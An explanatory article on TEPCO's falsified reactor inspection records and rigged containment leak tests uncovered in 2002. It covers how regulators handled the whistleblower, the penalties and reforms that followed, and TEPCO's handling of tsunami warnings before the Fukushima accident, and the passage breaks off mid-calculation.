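# TEPCO's falsified reactor inspection records (2002) and the Fukushima accident

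## What TEPCO hid in its inspection records, and how

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) is Japan's largest electric utility. In 2002 it owned 17 nuclear reactors: six at Fukushima Daiichi, four at nearby Fukushima Daini, and seven at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa on the opposite coast. On August 29, 2002, the country's nuclear regulator announced that TEPCO appeared to have falsified inspection records for 13 of these reactors during the late 1980s and the 1990s, hiding cracks and other faults. The government had first heard of the matter two years earlier from Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected reactors for General Electric (GE), the American company whose subsidiary checked TEPCO's plants under contract. More seriously, TEPCO admitted in October 2002 that staff at Fukushima Daiichi had rigged a government test of the vessel that should keep radioactive material in after an accident. The affair drew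 new attention after March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the same plant.

### The reactors and the inspections

TEPCO's plants use boiling-water reactors, in which water boils around the fuel and the steam goes directly to the turbine. A thick steel pressure vessel encloses the fuel. The core shroud, a large stainless-steel cylinder inside the vessel, surrounds the core. Tsuneo Futami, who managed Fukushima Daiichi from 1997 to 2000, explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A With a Former Fukushima Dai-1 Plant Manager* that water flows down the gap between the shroud and the vessel wall, then up through the core. The shroud also helps hold the fuel in position so that the control rods that stop the reaction can slide in. The steam dryer, above the core, removes droplets from the steam before it reaches the turbine.

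Stainless steel in hot reactor water can crack slowly where it is under tension, typically beside a weld, because welding leaves stress in the metal. This is called stress corrosion cracking, and it is an ordinary problem in ageing plants. Around 1994 operators were finding it in shrouds in the United States, Sweden, Germany and elsewhere, according to Chihiro Kamisawa and Satoshi Fujino's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups* (2002), a Nuke Info Tokyo article from a group critical of nuclear power. Replacing a shroud kept a reactor shut for about a year and cost about 8 billion yen, according to Futami.

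Japanese law required each reactor to shut down roughly once a year for a periodic inspection, with government inspectors present at the official tests. While the reactor was open, the operator also examined parts on its own responsibility, often through a contractor such as GE. The law did not cover these self-imposed inspections until October 2003, according to ATOMICA, a Japanese nuclear encyclopedia. Most of the cracks in the scandal turned up in self-imposed inspections, so the regulator usually knew only what TEPCO chose to report.

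The regulator was also close to the industry. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In January 2001 MITI became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), and a new agency within the ministry, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), took over regulation.

### The 29 cases

GE gave TEPCO a list of suspect cases in the spring and summer of 2002. Together with matters already before the government, there were 29 cases. TEPCO compared GE's English documents with its own files, interviewed about 70 people, and published the result on September 17. TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified (16 cases)* lists what the company admitted, component by component. Nine of the 16 cases concern core shrouds, and the rest involve steam dryers, covers, pipes and a housing for instruments. TEPCO found nothing improper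 in the other 13 cases.

The most common method was to leave findings out of the Japanese version of GE's inspection reports, which GE wrote in both Japanese and English. In all nine shroud cases, the Japanese version omitted cracks, or signs of cracks, that the inspectors had found. In at least seven of the nine, the English version recorded them, so the concealment depended on nobody comparing the two. The omissions were deliberate. At Fukushima Daini Unit 3 in 1997, inspectors saw signs of a crack running almost all the way round the shroud, but the Japanese report gave the result as "no abnormality". GE offered to correct the report, but TEPCO declined on the ground that the crack called for no countermeasures, according to *2F3−1 福島第二原子力発電所３号機−シュラウド*, TEPCO's case file on that shroud.

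When TEPCO did report a crack, it sometimes gave a false discovery date. It told MITI that it had discovered cracks in a pipe at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 in November 1996, two months after it actually had. Inspectors found a crack in the housing of an instrument at Unit 4 in 1992, and TEPCO reported it in 1997 with a false date of discovery. TEPCO asked the manufacturer to revise its data to match TEPCO's report to MITI, and later altered the records again to hide traces of that revision.

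TEPCO also hid repairs that could have revealed cracks. Workers welded three cracks in the Unit 1 steam dryer under water, and TEPCO kept no record of the job. This was the dryer in Sugaoka's complaint, and TEPCO had GE staff revise the inspection report on it. In 1993, inspectors found a crack in Unit 1's core spray sparger, a pipe that sprays water on the core in an emergency. TEPCO had four clamps fitted over the damage and painted black so that nobody would notice them. It told MITI about the crack in 1999, again with a false date. At Unit 5, staff hid even a loose bolt on a cover from the government inspector, then tightened it with an extra nut after the inspection.

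The most recent of these concealments was in October 2001, when TEPCO left signs of cracks it had already found at three reactors out of the shroud inspection plans METI had requested. By then, TEPCO had been answering the ministry's questions about Sugaoka's complaint for more than a year.

The 13 cases that TEPCO cleared are mostly routine matters, such as worn wedges in pumps, cracked bolts that it had replaced and reported, and a lost set of Allen wrenches. One clearance is harder to accept. In 1991, during the replacement of a cover at Unit 2, GE found signs of three small cracks, which workers ground away as part of the planned job. GE said that the description of cracks was deleted, at TEPCO's request, from its later English report on the removed metal. TEPCO's *1F2－3 福島第一原子力発電所２号機－アクセスホールカバー* includes GE's statement and notes that TEPCO had no copy of the metallurgical report. TEPCO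 still counted the case as proper. Because TEPCO was classifying its own conduct, its count of 16 improper cases is better read as the number it was willing to admit.

### The Unit 2 shroud, 1994 to 1998

At Fukushima Daiichi Unit 2, one omission about the shroud led to the next. The dates come from TEPCO's case file *1F2－1 福島第一原子力発電所２号機－シュラウド*.

During the shutdown that began in April 1994, GE found several cracks, including one that ran almost all the way around the cylinder. TEPCO reported that one to MITI and repaired it. It decided that the ministry did not need to know about the others, and the Japanese report omitted them. At the next shutdown, in the winter of 1995 to 1996, GE found a different crack that also ran almost all the way around. TEPCO reported nothing this time, although it had reported a similar crack in 1994.

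In July 1998 someone wrote anonymously to the government, saying that the lower part of the shroud had cracks. MITI's resident inspector at the plant prepared to check the old inspection results. The Japanese report already omitted the cracks, but the English one mentioned them, so TEPCO asked GE to delete those passages, after which the two versions agreed.

TEPCO was about to replace the shroud anyway, during a shutdown that started in August 1998. MITI gave notice that it would inspect the old shroud's welds before disposal. Staff propped a metal plate against the end of the old shroud's stand to hide the cracks at the bottom from the inspectors.

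By then the part was scrap, so its cracks could no longer delay a restart or endanger anyone. TEPCO's only remaining reason to hide them was that it had not reported them earlier. The tip was correct and specified where to look. MITI followed it up by checking documents and the metal itself, but TEPCO defeated both checks, partly because it knew about each beforehand.

### The containment leak tests

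The containment is a second steel shell around the pressure vessel. It is not needed in normal operation, but if a pipe breaks and radioactive steam escapes from the reactor, the containment should hold it. At Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 the shell is 32 metres high and two to three centimetres thick. Gas does not pass through the steel, but it can leak through any of the roughly 400 openings for pipes and cables. The law therefore required a leak test at every periodic inspection.

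Five outside lawyers hired by TEPCO, 前田, 岩渕 and colleagues (2002), give the fullest account of the fraud in *原子炉格納容器漏洩率検査に係る問題についての調査結果*. They worked from engineers' notebooks, contractors' memos and interviews.

In the test, staff close the containment, pump in nitrogen to about 2.6 atmospheres above outside pressure and let it settle. They cannot collect gas that escapes through hundreds of possible gaps, so they calculate the loss from the fall in pressure, as a percentage of the contents per day. But cooling by one degree lowers the pressure by about 0.3% even without a leak, which is close to the 0.348% a day that Unit 1 was allowed to leak. To cancel that effect, staff measure the pressure against sealed reference vessels inside the containment, which warm and cool along with it. The company takes readings for six hours as a rehearsal, then for another six hours in front of the government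 inspector.

The method assumes that no gas enters while the readings run. If someone feeds air in, then

measured leakage = true leakage − injected air

and a containment with a serious leak can pass.

On June 12, 1991, staff pressurized Unit 1's containment, but it would not hold pressure. They spent the next day searching for the leak and tightening valves. A deputy section chief wrote in his notebook that the leakage was around 2% a day, and a contractor's memo of the same date gives 1.3%. Both figures are several times the pass mark. The official test was due at ten the next morning. Late that afternoon, five TEPCO employees, the most senior of whom was a department head, decided to feed compressed air into the containment through the main steam line. Workers from the contractor, Hitachi, opened the valve that evening. The inspector, who knew nothing of this, recorded a leak rate of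 0.098% a day and the verdict "good".

Nobody had found the leak when the reactor restarted in July. Some months before the 1992 test, TEPCO and Hitachi staff agreed that they would have to inject air again if the problem recurred. It did, but this time they traced the main leak to a pair of valves on a drain line. They blocked the line further down with a metal plate, outside the boundary the test was meant to check. A notebook entry for the next morning gives a leak rate of 0.328%, which barely passed. They also injected air, at a flow rate that a Hitachi engineer had calculated in advance would lower the result by 0.145 percentage points. The official reading was 0.127% a day.

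That engineer later added the 0.145% of injected air to the average reading of 0.12% and called the total, 0.265%, the true leak rate. This is below the pass mark even without the injected air, but it counts the plate blocking the drain line as part of the containment. He estimated the leakage through that line at 1.6% a day, and adding it back gives about 1.9%. This total is rough because the estimate dates from the first hours after pressurisation, when readings are least steady, but it is close to the notebook figure from 1991. Hitachi's staff also believed that the drain valves had been leaking in 1991.

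Modern Power Systems reported that the containment was really leaking 2% of its contents a day, against a permitted maximum of 0.45% and a rigged result of 0.12%. Nuclear Engineering International repeated these as figures "reported elsewhere". The permitted maximum is wrong, and the 1.88% difference between the real and rigged rates doesn't show how much air was injected each day, because the leak is from 1991 and the result is from 1992. For 1991 the evidence supports only a range. If the containment was still losing between 1.3% and 2% a day during the official test, the injected air made up for roughly 1.2% to 1.9%.

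TEPCO replaced the drain valves during the shutdown that began in September 1993. Until then, Unit 1 had run for most of a year with a leak nobody could locate, and for more than another year with valves the maintenance section knew were faulty. 前田 and colleagues found no sign that the plant's superintendent or head office knew of the injections, and no evidence of fraud in TEPCO's other leak tests. TEPCO itself checked most of those other tests (more than 200), under a plan the lawyers had set. The company disclosed further falsifications in 2007.

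### TEPCO's explanation, and how far it reaches

TEPCO's *Motives and Background to Problems with Maintenance Work at Nuclear Power Plants* gives the company's explanation for the crack cases. Maintenance staff and their managers cared most about finishing the periodic inspection and restarting the reactor on schedule, and reporting a fault put the schedule at risk. It was unclear how serious a fault had to be before the company had to report it. The technical standards for each plant were those of its commissioning, so a part with even a small crack might no longer comply, however strong it still was. (Japan adopted a rule for judging whether a cracked part was still fit for service only after the scandal.) If a repair called for a method new to the regulator, approval tended to take a long time.

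According to TEPCO, this made staff want to avoid reporting anything that had no bearing on safety. They dreaded the public reaction to any trouble at a nuclear plant, and they were sure that they understood nuclear power better than anyone else. They came to believe that they were entitled to keep quiet as long as there was no danger. They deleted faults from the records to avoid arguments about whether they should have reported them, then falsified dates and older records to keep everything consistent. Internal audits failed to stop this. The nuclear sections were small and closed, and people in them did not speak up.

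This is a believable account of the cracks. It explains the odd selectiveness at Unit 2 in 1994, and its last step fits the metal plate of 1998. It is also convenient for TEPCO because it puts much of the blame on the rules.

Most of the reasons TEPCO gave for not reporting faults do not apply to the leak tests. The test had a numerical pass mark, and the plant's legally binding safety rules set a limit of 0.5% a day, so the reporting threshold was clear. No novel repair was waiting for approval. A containment exists only for safety, so any leak in it is relevant to safety. The remaining reasons are the schedule and the staff's confidence in their own judgement. The lawyers found both: summer demand for electricity was approaching, a failed test would have meant starting again, and staff reasoned that no accident in Japan had ever required a containment and that none was likely to. In its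 final report to the minister, *原子炉格納容器漏洩率検査に係る問題について（最終報告）* (2002), TEPCO conceded that employees had used their own view of safety as an excuse and that the company had let steady supply take priority over the rules. Staff therefore applied the belief that harmless faults could go unreported even when nobody had shown that a fault was harmless, as with the 1991 leak, whose location nobody knew.

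Staff could also delay a test despite the schedule. In March 1996 the section chief responsible for Unit 2 faced the same trouble, a high leak rate with no known source. He told the inspector that the plant was not ready. The contractor found the leak the same day, and the test took place two days later. The chief told the lawyers that nobody in his section had suggested injecting air, which would not have fixed anything. The plant's records confirm the delay.

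### How serious the regulator thought it was

NISA, unlike TEPCO, sorted the 29 cases by which rules TEPCO might have broken. Its preliminary findings of September 13, as reported by The Japan Times, listed six cases as possible failures to meet technical requirements, five as neglect or falsification of inspection results, four as a poor attitude to safety, and 14 as only technical disagreement between TEPCO and GE. The six most serious cases were cracked shrouds at five reactors in Fukushima and the Unit 1 steam dryer. By October 1, the number of cases listed as a poor attitude to safety had risen to five and the number of disagreements had fallen to 13, according to *東京電力（株）の点検作業不正記載について* (2002), a summary from Japan's Atomic Energy Commission (原子力委員会). This brought NISA's total of faulty cases to 16, the same as TEPCO's.

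TEPCO and NISA gave nearly the same assessment of the danger. TEPCO said that none of the 16 cases had posed a safety problem, and NISA had already announced on August 29 that the 29 cases would have no serious direct effect on plant safety. TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* shows that the company gave NISA its final safety analysis of the suspect parts the day before that announcement. Kamisawa and Fujino objected that the agency's assessment rested on TEPCO's own calculation. GE, which had carried out many of the inspections and altered some of the reports, had also told TEPCO in June that the cases had no serious effect on safety.

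The cracks were not necessarily dangerous, and they posed a risk mostly in combination with some other failure. Kamisawa, drawing on a 1996 report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wrote in Nuke Info Tokyo that a badly cracked shroud might break apart if a large pipe ruptured, and could then interfere with the emergency spray and the control rods. He added that Japanese safety reviews had never analysed an accident that began with a cracked shroud. TEPCO may well have been right that its shrouds would hold, but the ministry could not check this while the company concealed the cracks.

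Both tallies predate TEPCO's admission about the leak tests, a deception NISA judged much more harshly. NISA noted that no radioactivity had escaped, but it called the deception extremely malicious and unprecedented because TEPCO had deliberately obstructed a state inspection of equipment vital to the reactor's safety. It moved to shut Unit 1 down for a year.

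## How regulators handled the whistleblower's report, and what penalties followed

Kei Sugaoka's letter reached MITI on July 3, 2000, nearly 26 months before the government announced the scandal. For the first 15 of those months, officials investigated mainly by questioning the company itself.

### The ministry asks TEPCO

In his letter, as quoted in the Atomic Energy Commission's summary, Sugaoka wrote that inspectors had found cracks in six places in the Unit 1 steam dryer in 1989, bad enough for the dryer to need replacing, and that he had had to sign a report that omitted them. The Japan Times reported in 2002 that the letter concerned cracks in the core shroud, but that appears to be a mistake, because the ministry's first questions to TEPCO were all about the dryer.

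Officials put those questions by telephone on July 4. TEPCO's detailed account of the inquiry lists them: whether there had been six cracks instead of the two TEPCO had reported, whether workers had installed the dryer the wrong way round, whether the reported discovery date was true, and whether a videotape made for the ministry existed. TEPCO answered the next day. It handed over a microfilmed inspection report that listed three cracks, and said it had reported the two that seemed serious enough. It could confirm none of the other claims. (If the three cracks that workers had secretly welded were separate from the three on the microfilm, the total is Sugaoka's six.)

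The ministry then had TEPCO ask GE for its records. GE's subsidiary replied on July 12 that it had kept none, and TEPCO sent two employees to check the subsidiary's filing system. The ministry thus relied on the company under suspicion to confirm that the records no longer existed. In September, officials went to the plant, read the inspection report and looked at pieces of the dryer TEPCO had replaced in 1991, but found nothing to support the allegation.

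Sugaoka wrote again in November to ask whether the ministry knew that GE had dismissed an engineer for deliberately leaving a wrench under a reactor's shroud in 1994. On December 25 the ministry gave TEPCO a written request covering both matters and said it would now treat them under the nuclear law's procedure for reports of violations. TEPCO objected that nobody had explained how the procedure worked, but accepted the papers when the ministry insisted.

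NISA took over the case in January 2001. In June it told TEPCO to approach GE again, and GE's subsidiary answered that the person in charge of the 1989 inspection had left. In August TEPCO reported that its site manager could not remember how many cracks there had been. It added that a reversed dryer would have been harmless because the part was symmetrical. On the missing wrench, TEPCO replied that Unit 1's shroud had not been replaced at the time in question. The request had named the wrong reactor, and GE pointed out in May 2002 that the wrench belonged to Unit 3.

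On October 11, 2001, NISA told TEPCO that it accepted these answers but would check with GE itself. Modern Power Systems, citing a source in Japan, reported that the ministry first contacted GE that November about the concealment.

### GE's copies

The direct approach to GE produced evidence within a few months. In February 2002 GE told TEPCO that an internal search had found a report on the 1989 dryer inspection, and asked for permission to give it to NISA because GE owed TEPCO confidentiality. TEPCO did not recognise the document and asked what it was for. TEPCO had received no answer when it consented on March 6. On March 19 GE told NISA it suspected that other inspection reports had also been altered.

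GE told TEPCO of 24 further cases in May and raised that count to 26 in June, when it also said that its staff had altered records at TEPCO's request. The two matters from Sugaoka's letters and one late addition brought the total to 29. TEPCO's investigators concluded that nearly everything GE had described was correct, and that the conduct had gone on for years in an organised way.

TEPCO could revise its own files, and it could prepare the plant before officials visited, as it had after an anonymous tip in 1998, but it did not control GE's archive. According to Modern Power Systems, GE supplied copies of documents that TEPCO had destroyed a year after the inspections.

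Contractors' files were still an unreliable safeguard. GE's subsidiary had said in 2000 that it had no relevant records, some of the subsidiary's staff had helped with the falsification, and GE sought its customer's consent before disclosing the dryer report. Hitachi deleted a crack finding for TEPCO in 1992, and its spokesman said a senior official had agreed to this because TEPCO was a client. GE said its management had not known of any systematic irregularities for months after Sugaoka's allegations, and it suspended four employees.

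NISA knew by March 2002 that the problem went beyond the dryer, but it and TEPCO prioritized the dryer until August. TEPCO first described the other 26 cases to the agency on August 7. When the matter became public on August 29, TEPCO's press release attributed the discovery to a notification from GE's subsidiary. That is true of most of the cases, but GE had searched its files because NISA was following up Sugaoka's letters. At a public forum held by the Atomic Energy Commission that November, a panellist said that neither the false inspection records nor the rigged leak tests would have come out without insiders.

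### What happened to Sugaoka

MITI revealed Sugaoka's identity to TEPCO in papers the company received on December 25, 2000. According to The Japan Times, the papers carried his signature and came with records of his conversations with officials that included his name. MITI's nuclear safety section had the case at the time, and NISA inherited it after being created on January 6, 2001. The Japan Times and *Culture of Complicity Tied to Stricken Nuclear Plant*, a New York Times investigation (Onishi and Belson, 2011), both wrongly blamed NISA for the leak.

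Sugaoka had asked for anonymity in August 2000, but in his November letter he agreed that the ministry could identify him to those concerned. This makes the ministry's disclosure of his name to TEPCO less clearly a breach of confidence, although "those concerned" did not necessarily include the company he was accusing. A committee that METI set up in September 2002 to review the investigation called the disclosure extremely inappropriate. TEPCO had not needed the name to respond, and the ministry had also passed on other private information.

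According to Onishi and Belson, the disclosure effectively barred Sugaoka from the nuclear industry. Hideyuki Ban noted in Nuke Info Tokyo's *Govt Agency Proposes “Defects Standards” and Citizens Against the Plan* that GE had already laid Sugaoka off for another reason.

The law gave Sugaoka little protection. Parliament had amended the nuclear law after a September 1999 accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains in *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* that the amendment protected employees from discriminatory treatment for reporting violations. Sugaoka had worked for a contractor, so it was unclear whether the procedure covered him. In January 2001 NISA decided to accept reports from people outside the operator's workforce, which allowed the investigation to proceed.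 Ban doubted that this decision would have protected the job of someone still employed by a contractor.

### The penalties

The first penalties came from TEPCO itself, which announced five resignations on September 2, 2002: the chairman, Hiroshi Araki; the president, Nobuya Minami; the executive vice president for nuclear power, Toshiaki Enomoto; and two counsellors, Gaishi Hiraiwa and Shoh Nasu. In a notice on September 17, TEPCO named all of them except Enomoto to new posts as advisers. By 2011 Enomoto was also advising the company, according to an Associated Press investigation in The Washington Times (2011).

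The same notice set out penalties for 35 other people in the nuclear division:

| Penalty | People |
|---|---|
| Demotion from managing director to director | 1 |
| 30% pay cut for six months | 3 |
| 10% pay cut for one month | 1 |
| Pay cut for one month, percentage not given | 14 |
| "Stern warning" | 11 |
| "Caution" | 5 |

The demoted director was Tsuneo Futami, the former manager of Fukushima Daiichi. After the leak-test fraud came out, TEPCO dismissed one employee and punished eight more, Modern Power Systems reported, and Hitachi cut the pay of its president and several other executives.

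The government's response to the cracks was mild. On August 30 NISA ordered all the utilities to inspect their own plants for similar falsification, and planned spot inspections of TEPCO's headquarters and its three plants. The Japan Times reported that eight reactors might still contain cracked parts, and that NISA let them keep running because it saw no serious danger. On October 1 METI gave TEPCO a formal warning and ordered special safety inspections and stricter periodic ones.

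The leak tests brought the only severe sanction, a one-year suspension of Unit 1. It was the longest suspension any commercial reactor in Japan had received, and the heaviest administrative penalty short of losing the licence. TEPCO's president said on October 25, 2002, that the company had received the order that day, but another TEPCO release of the same date called the shutdown voluntary. The Japan Times' *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension* (2002) reported that NISA was planning the penalty and would formally decide only after it began questioning TEPCO officials on November 22. On November 19, the Atomic Energy Commission still described the suspension as planned. TEPCO therefore stopped the reactor in October, but the binding order came no earlier than late November.

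NISA also required leak tests at TEPCO's other reactors. TEPCO scheduled staggered shutdowns between January and April 2003 because electricity was already short, and by mid-April all 17 reactors were idle. The tests were a safety check rather than a punishment, but TEPCO lost far more output from them than from the suspension. Fukushima and Niigata prefectures also withdrew their consent to TEPCO's plan to burn fuel containing plutonium, and the company postponed four new reactors.

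TEPCO paid no fine, and NISA filed no criminal complaint over the leak tests. Rigging a government test was an offence under the electricity law, but the authorities had only three years to prosecute it, and that period had run out by 1995 for the tests of 1991 and 1992. NISA could still suspend the reactor because TEPCO had also broken its plant safety rules under a separate nuclear law.

TEPCO left known cracks out of its shroud inspection plans as late as October 2001, less than a year before the announcement. In such recent cases, the law may have been the obstacle to penalties. NISA classed five of the 29 cases as failures to report, or false reports, under government guidance, which is weaker than a statutory duty. Modern Power Systems reported that METI considered prosecutions in 2002, but the Associated Press found that, as of 2011, TEPCO had never paid a fine for falsifying records.

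The regulators' response in the two years before August 2002 can fairly be called non-enforcement, but TEPCO's later loss of a reactor for a year was a real penalty. Enforcement was still uneven. TEPCO faced a serious legal sanction for rigging two tests but almost none for hiding cracks for more than a decade, and the government left the punishment of individuals largely to the company.

### What the reforms changed

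Parliament amended the law in the autumn of 2002, largely as a METI committee had proposed on October 1. Operators' self-imposed inspections became a legal duty, and operators had to keep records of them. They also had to write quality assurance, a documented system for checking their own work, into the safety programmes that their licences required. Government inspectors would verify that they followed it. The government formed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES) from three existing technical organisations to carry out inspections, review the operators' own inspections and supply NISA with safety analysis. JNES began work in 2003.

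Parliament also raised the maximum fine for a false report, to about $1.2 million according to the Associated Press. That was roughly 100 million yen at the 2011 exchange rate. A member of the public at the Atomic Energy Commission's forum estimated that stopping a reactor cost 100 million yen a day. If that is about right, the maximum fine equalled the cost of a one-day shutdown, and the threat of a shutdown remained a much stronger deterrent. That threat also gave utilities a reason to hide faults. By 2011 no utility had received the maximum fine.

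Some of the changes were weaker in practice than on paper. Ban pointed out that operators had to keep records of self-imposed inspections but did not have to submit them to the regulator, so an inspector would still have to know what to ask for. After the leak-test fraud, NISA promised surprise checks that would begin with the preparations for a test. In 2011 the Associated Press reported that Japan's nuclear inspections included no surprise visits.

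In *Preventive Measures*, TEPCO promised audit departments independent of the power stations, a contact point for employees' concerns, and regular meetings at which local representatives would see inspection reports. TEPCO's president chaired the company's new ethics committee, which included outside lawyers and academics.

### The fitness-for-service rule

The most disputed reform was the rule that lets operators keep using a part with a flaw if analysis shows it will remain strong enough. They measure the crack, then calculate how fast it will grow and whether the weakened part could still bear its loads. If it could, they may run the reactor and inspect the crack again later.

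Supporters saw the rule as a fix for the old as-commissioned standard, which no ageing plant could meet. Many Western countries had adopted such rules early on. Enomoto, the former TEPCO vice president, blamed Japan's delay on public hostility to nuclear power, which he said made it hard for utilities and regulators to tell people that reactors could safely run with cracks.

Opponents thought the government was legalising what TEPCO had hidden. Ban wrote that a reactor could now run with cracks around half the circumference of its shroud, whereas the operator would previously have had to stop and repair it. He expected utilities to use the rule to cut costs as competition in the electricity market grew. Fukushima's prefectural assembly voted against the rule in October 2002. In Nuke Info Tokyo, Kamisawa and Fujino objected that NISA was easing its rules just after a scandal that they blamed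 on failed regulation.

The rule permitted some of what TEPCO had concealed, but it was also sound engineering, provided that the operator measured the cracks correctly and reported them truthfully. Measuring them correctly was already difficult in March 2003. TEPCO said on March 11 that, for the cracked pipes that circulate water through the reactor, it would have to confirm its ultrasonic measurements with an improved method before it could assess the pipes' strength. It chose to replace the pipes or remove the cracks. A government panel concluded that the shroud cracks needed only regular inspection, not immediate repair, but TEPCO said it would remove all but the most minor of these too.

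The second condition depended on the same company that had falsified its records. A fitness-for-service rule weakens the motive to hide harmless cracks but not dangerous ones, which would still mean a shutdown.

### Capture, weakness or caution

After the announcement, NISA explained that it had needed time to protect the informant and had not known whether it had the right to investigate. The second claim had some basis, because the law did not yet cover self-imposed inspections and nobody had established whether a contractor's worker could use the reporting procedure. But NISA answered that question itself in January 2001, 19 months before the announcement. METI's review committee found that the government should have used its legal power to demand a report from TEPCO much earlier. Such a demand got a quick response on October 25, 2002, when the minister ordered TEPCO to report immediately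 on the leak tests. TEPCO had planned to report in November, but it submitted an interim report the same day.

The claim about protecting Sugaoka is weaker, since the ministry had given TEPCO his name. It also doesn't explain why officials didn't contact him directly early on, which the committee also criticized. A recent case shows that a regulator can investigate while protecting an informant. In February 2025 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which replaced NISA in 2012, learned from a whistleblower that Chubu Electric had selected data that understated the earthquake risk at its Hamaoka plant. According to nippon.com's *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (2026), the NRA questioned the company from May and kept the matter out of its usual public records, partly to protect the informant. Chubu confirmed the fraud that December.

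Many critics believed the regulator delayed because it served the industry. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between regulating and promoting it during their careers. Retired officials went to work for the utilities. Onishi and Belson, citing data from Japan's Communist Party, reported that four former top ministry officials had served one after another as vice presidents of TEPCO between 1959 and 2010. In 2011 the Associated Press examined 95 people at three nuclear regulatory bodies and found that 26 had ties to the industry or to groups that promoted it.

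At least 87% of the executives at nine utilities donated to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's fundraising body in 2001, giving 33.9 million yen in all. Executives of the same rank gave nearly the same amount. TEPCO called the gifts personal, but a former director told The Japan Times that they were in effect corporate donations.

This evidence varies in strength. The donations went to a party, not to the regulator. The count of 26 dates from nine years after the scandal and includes members of advisory panels, where some industry experience is hard to avoid. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body, showed a more direct sign of deference in 1992. It asked the industry for reasons not to prepare for a total loss of power at a nuclear plant, then adopted a text that TEPCO had written, according to The Japan Times' *NRA secretariat must halt collusion* (2013). Citing unnamed sources,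 Kamisawa and Fujino made the graver charge that MITI itself had told utilities to hide accident reports. They added that NISA never investigated the ministry.

None of this proves that any official stalled Sugaoka's case as a favour to TEPCO. NISA's approach to GE in October 2001, after TEPCO had given it an easy excuse to close the case, is evidence against it. Lack of expertise may explain much of the earlier passivity. Satoshi Sato, an engineer with nearly 30 years in the industry, told Onishi and Belson that the agency had the authority to regulate utilities but could not independently evaluate what they proposed. A regulator that cannot do this has to rely on the companies, whether or not it wants to please them.

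METI disciplined six people over the affair, including the head of NISA, but kept the agency within the ministry. The governor of Aomori, another prefecture with nuclear facilities, asked the government to separate the two. Ban reported that the government was instead offering to raise NISA's rank within METI to that of the agency that promoted nuclear power.

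## Whether the 2002 scandal was a warning of the Fukushima accident

The cracks that TEPCO hid did not cause the Fukushima Daiichi meltdowns. On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded emergency generators, switchgear and batteries. Operators could no longer cool the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3, and the fuel melted. TEPCO had long since scrapped the cracked shroud at Unit 2 and replaced the leaking drain valves at Unit 1. An inquiry by Japan's parliament, the Diet, could not rule out that the earthquake had opened a small leak in Unit 1's pipes before the tsunami arrived. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority rejected that idea in 2014, and it concerns earthquake damage rather than the concealed cracks.

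In his preface to the Diet inquiry's 2012 report, its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, made the more serious claim that the same habits produced both the scandal and the accident. He wrote that resisting regulators and covering up small accidents had become accepted practice, and that the mindset behind these practices led to the disaster. If he was right, similar behaviour should appear in how TEPCO and NISA handled evidence about tsunamis.

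### The tsunami warnings, 2002 to 2011

Units 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above sea level, and TEPCO's design allowed for a tsunami of about 6 metres. TEPCO calculated that height using a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in February 2002. It assumed that no major "tsunami earthquake", a type that raises a much larger wave than its shaking would suggest, would occur off Fukushima. On July 31, 2002, however, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion judged that a magnitude 8 tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima.

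In August 2002, the month it announced the inspection scandal, NISA asked TEPCO to calculate the tsunami that such an earthquake would send towards the plant. A TEPCO engineer wrote in an email, later used as evidence in court, that he had resisted the request for about 40 minutes. NISA settled for TEPCO's promise to consider the matter in its research on tsunami probabilities. In 2020 the Sendai High Court, ruling for residents who had sued the state, criticised NISA for meekly accepting an answer that the court considered close to insincere.

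Almost six years passed before TEPCO had the calculation done. Okuyama reconstructs what happened from court records in *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter of a ten-year review of the accident. In 2006 the government revised its earthquake guidelines, which also covered tsunamis, and NISA told utilities to check their existing plants against them. TEPCO's civil engineers decided around December 2007 that they had to use the 2002 assessment. In the spring of 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could hit the site, and the engineers began to study a breakwater and a seawall.

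On July 31, 2008, Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the 2002 assessment further. The old design height would stand until the society reported. Makoto Takao, who managed the tsunami group, later testified that he "lost heart". His superior Toshiaki Sakai saw the decision as a way to buy time. Kazuhiko Yamashita, second in command of the department that oversaw them, told prosecutors he had thought that measures against such a wave were unrealistic. He admitted that there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling the group.

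The postponement also blocked cheaper precautions. In 2009 the tsunami group proposed a team from several specialities, because civil engineers could design a seawall but knew little about protecting pumps and switchgear. Sakai raised the matter with the manager responsible for the earthquake resistance of equipment, who asked how he could give busy manufacturers the problem when the water level was not settled. It was unsettled because Muto had sent the question out for study. Okuyama found no sign that the proposal went any further.

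NISA knew only part of this. In September 2009 TEPCO told it about a separate estimate of eight to nine metres, based on a tsunami in 869. That was well above the design height, but NISA did not demand protection. TEPCO did not give NISA the 15.7-metre figure until March 7, 2011, four days before the accident. The company was also trying to soften a new edition of the government's assessment. At a meeting on March 3, its staff asked officials to change a passage that could suggest the earthquake of 869 had been one of a series. By March 8 the draft included a new sentence about insufficient data.

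### The risk TEPCO published and the risk it knew

TEPCO's published figures made the plant look safer than the company's own engineers thought it was. According to Okuyama, TEPCO estimated in reports in 2002 and 2004 that the frequency of containment failure at Units 1 to 4 was 1.0 to 1.5 times in 100 million years. These figures covered only faults that begin inside the plant, such as a broken pipe, and left out earthquakes and tsunamis.

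For a tsunami, the calculation is roughly:

annual chance of core damage = chance that water tops the site × chance that the flooding then ruins the core

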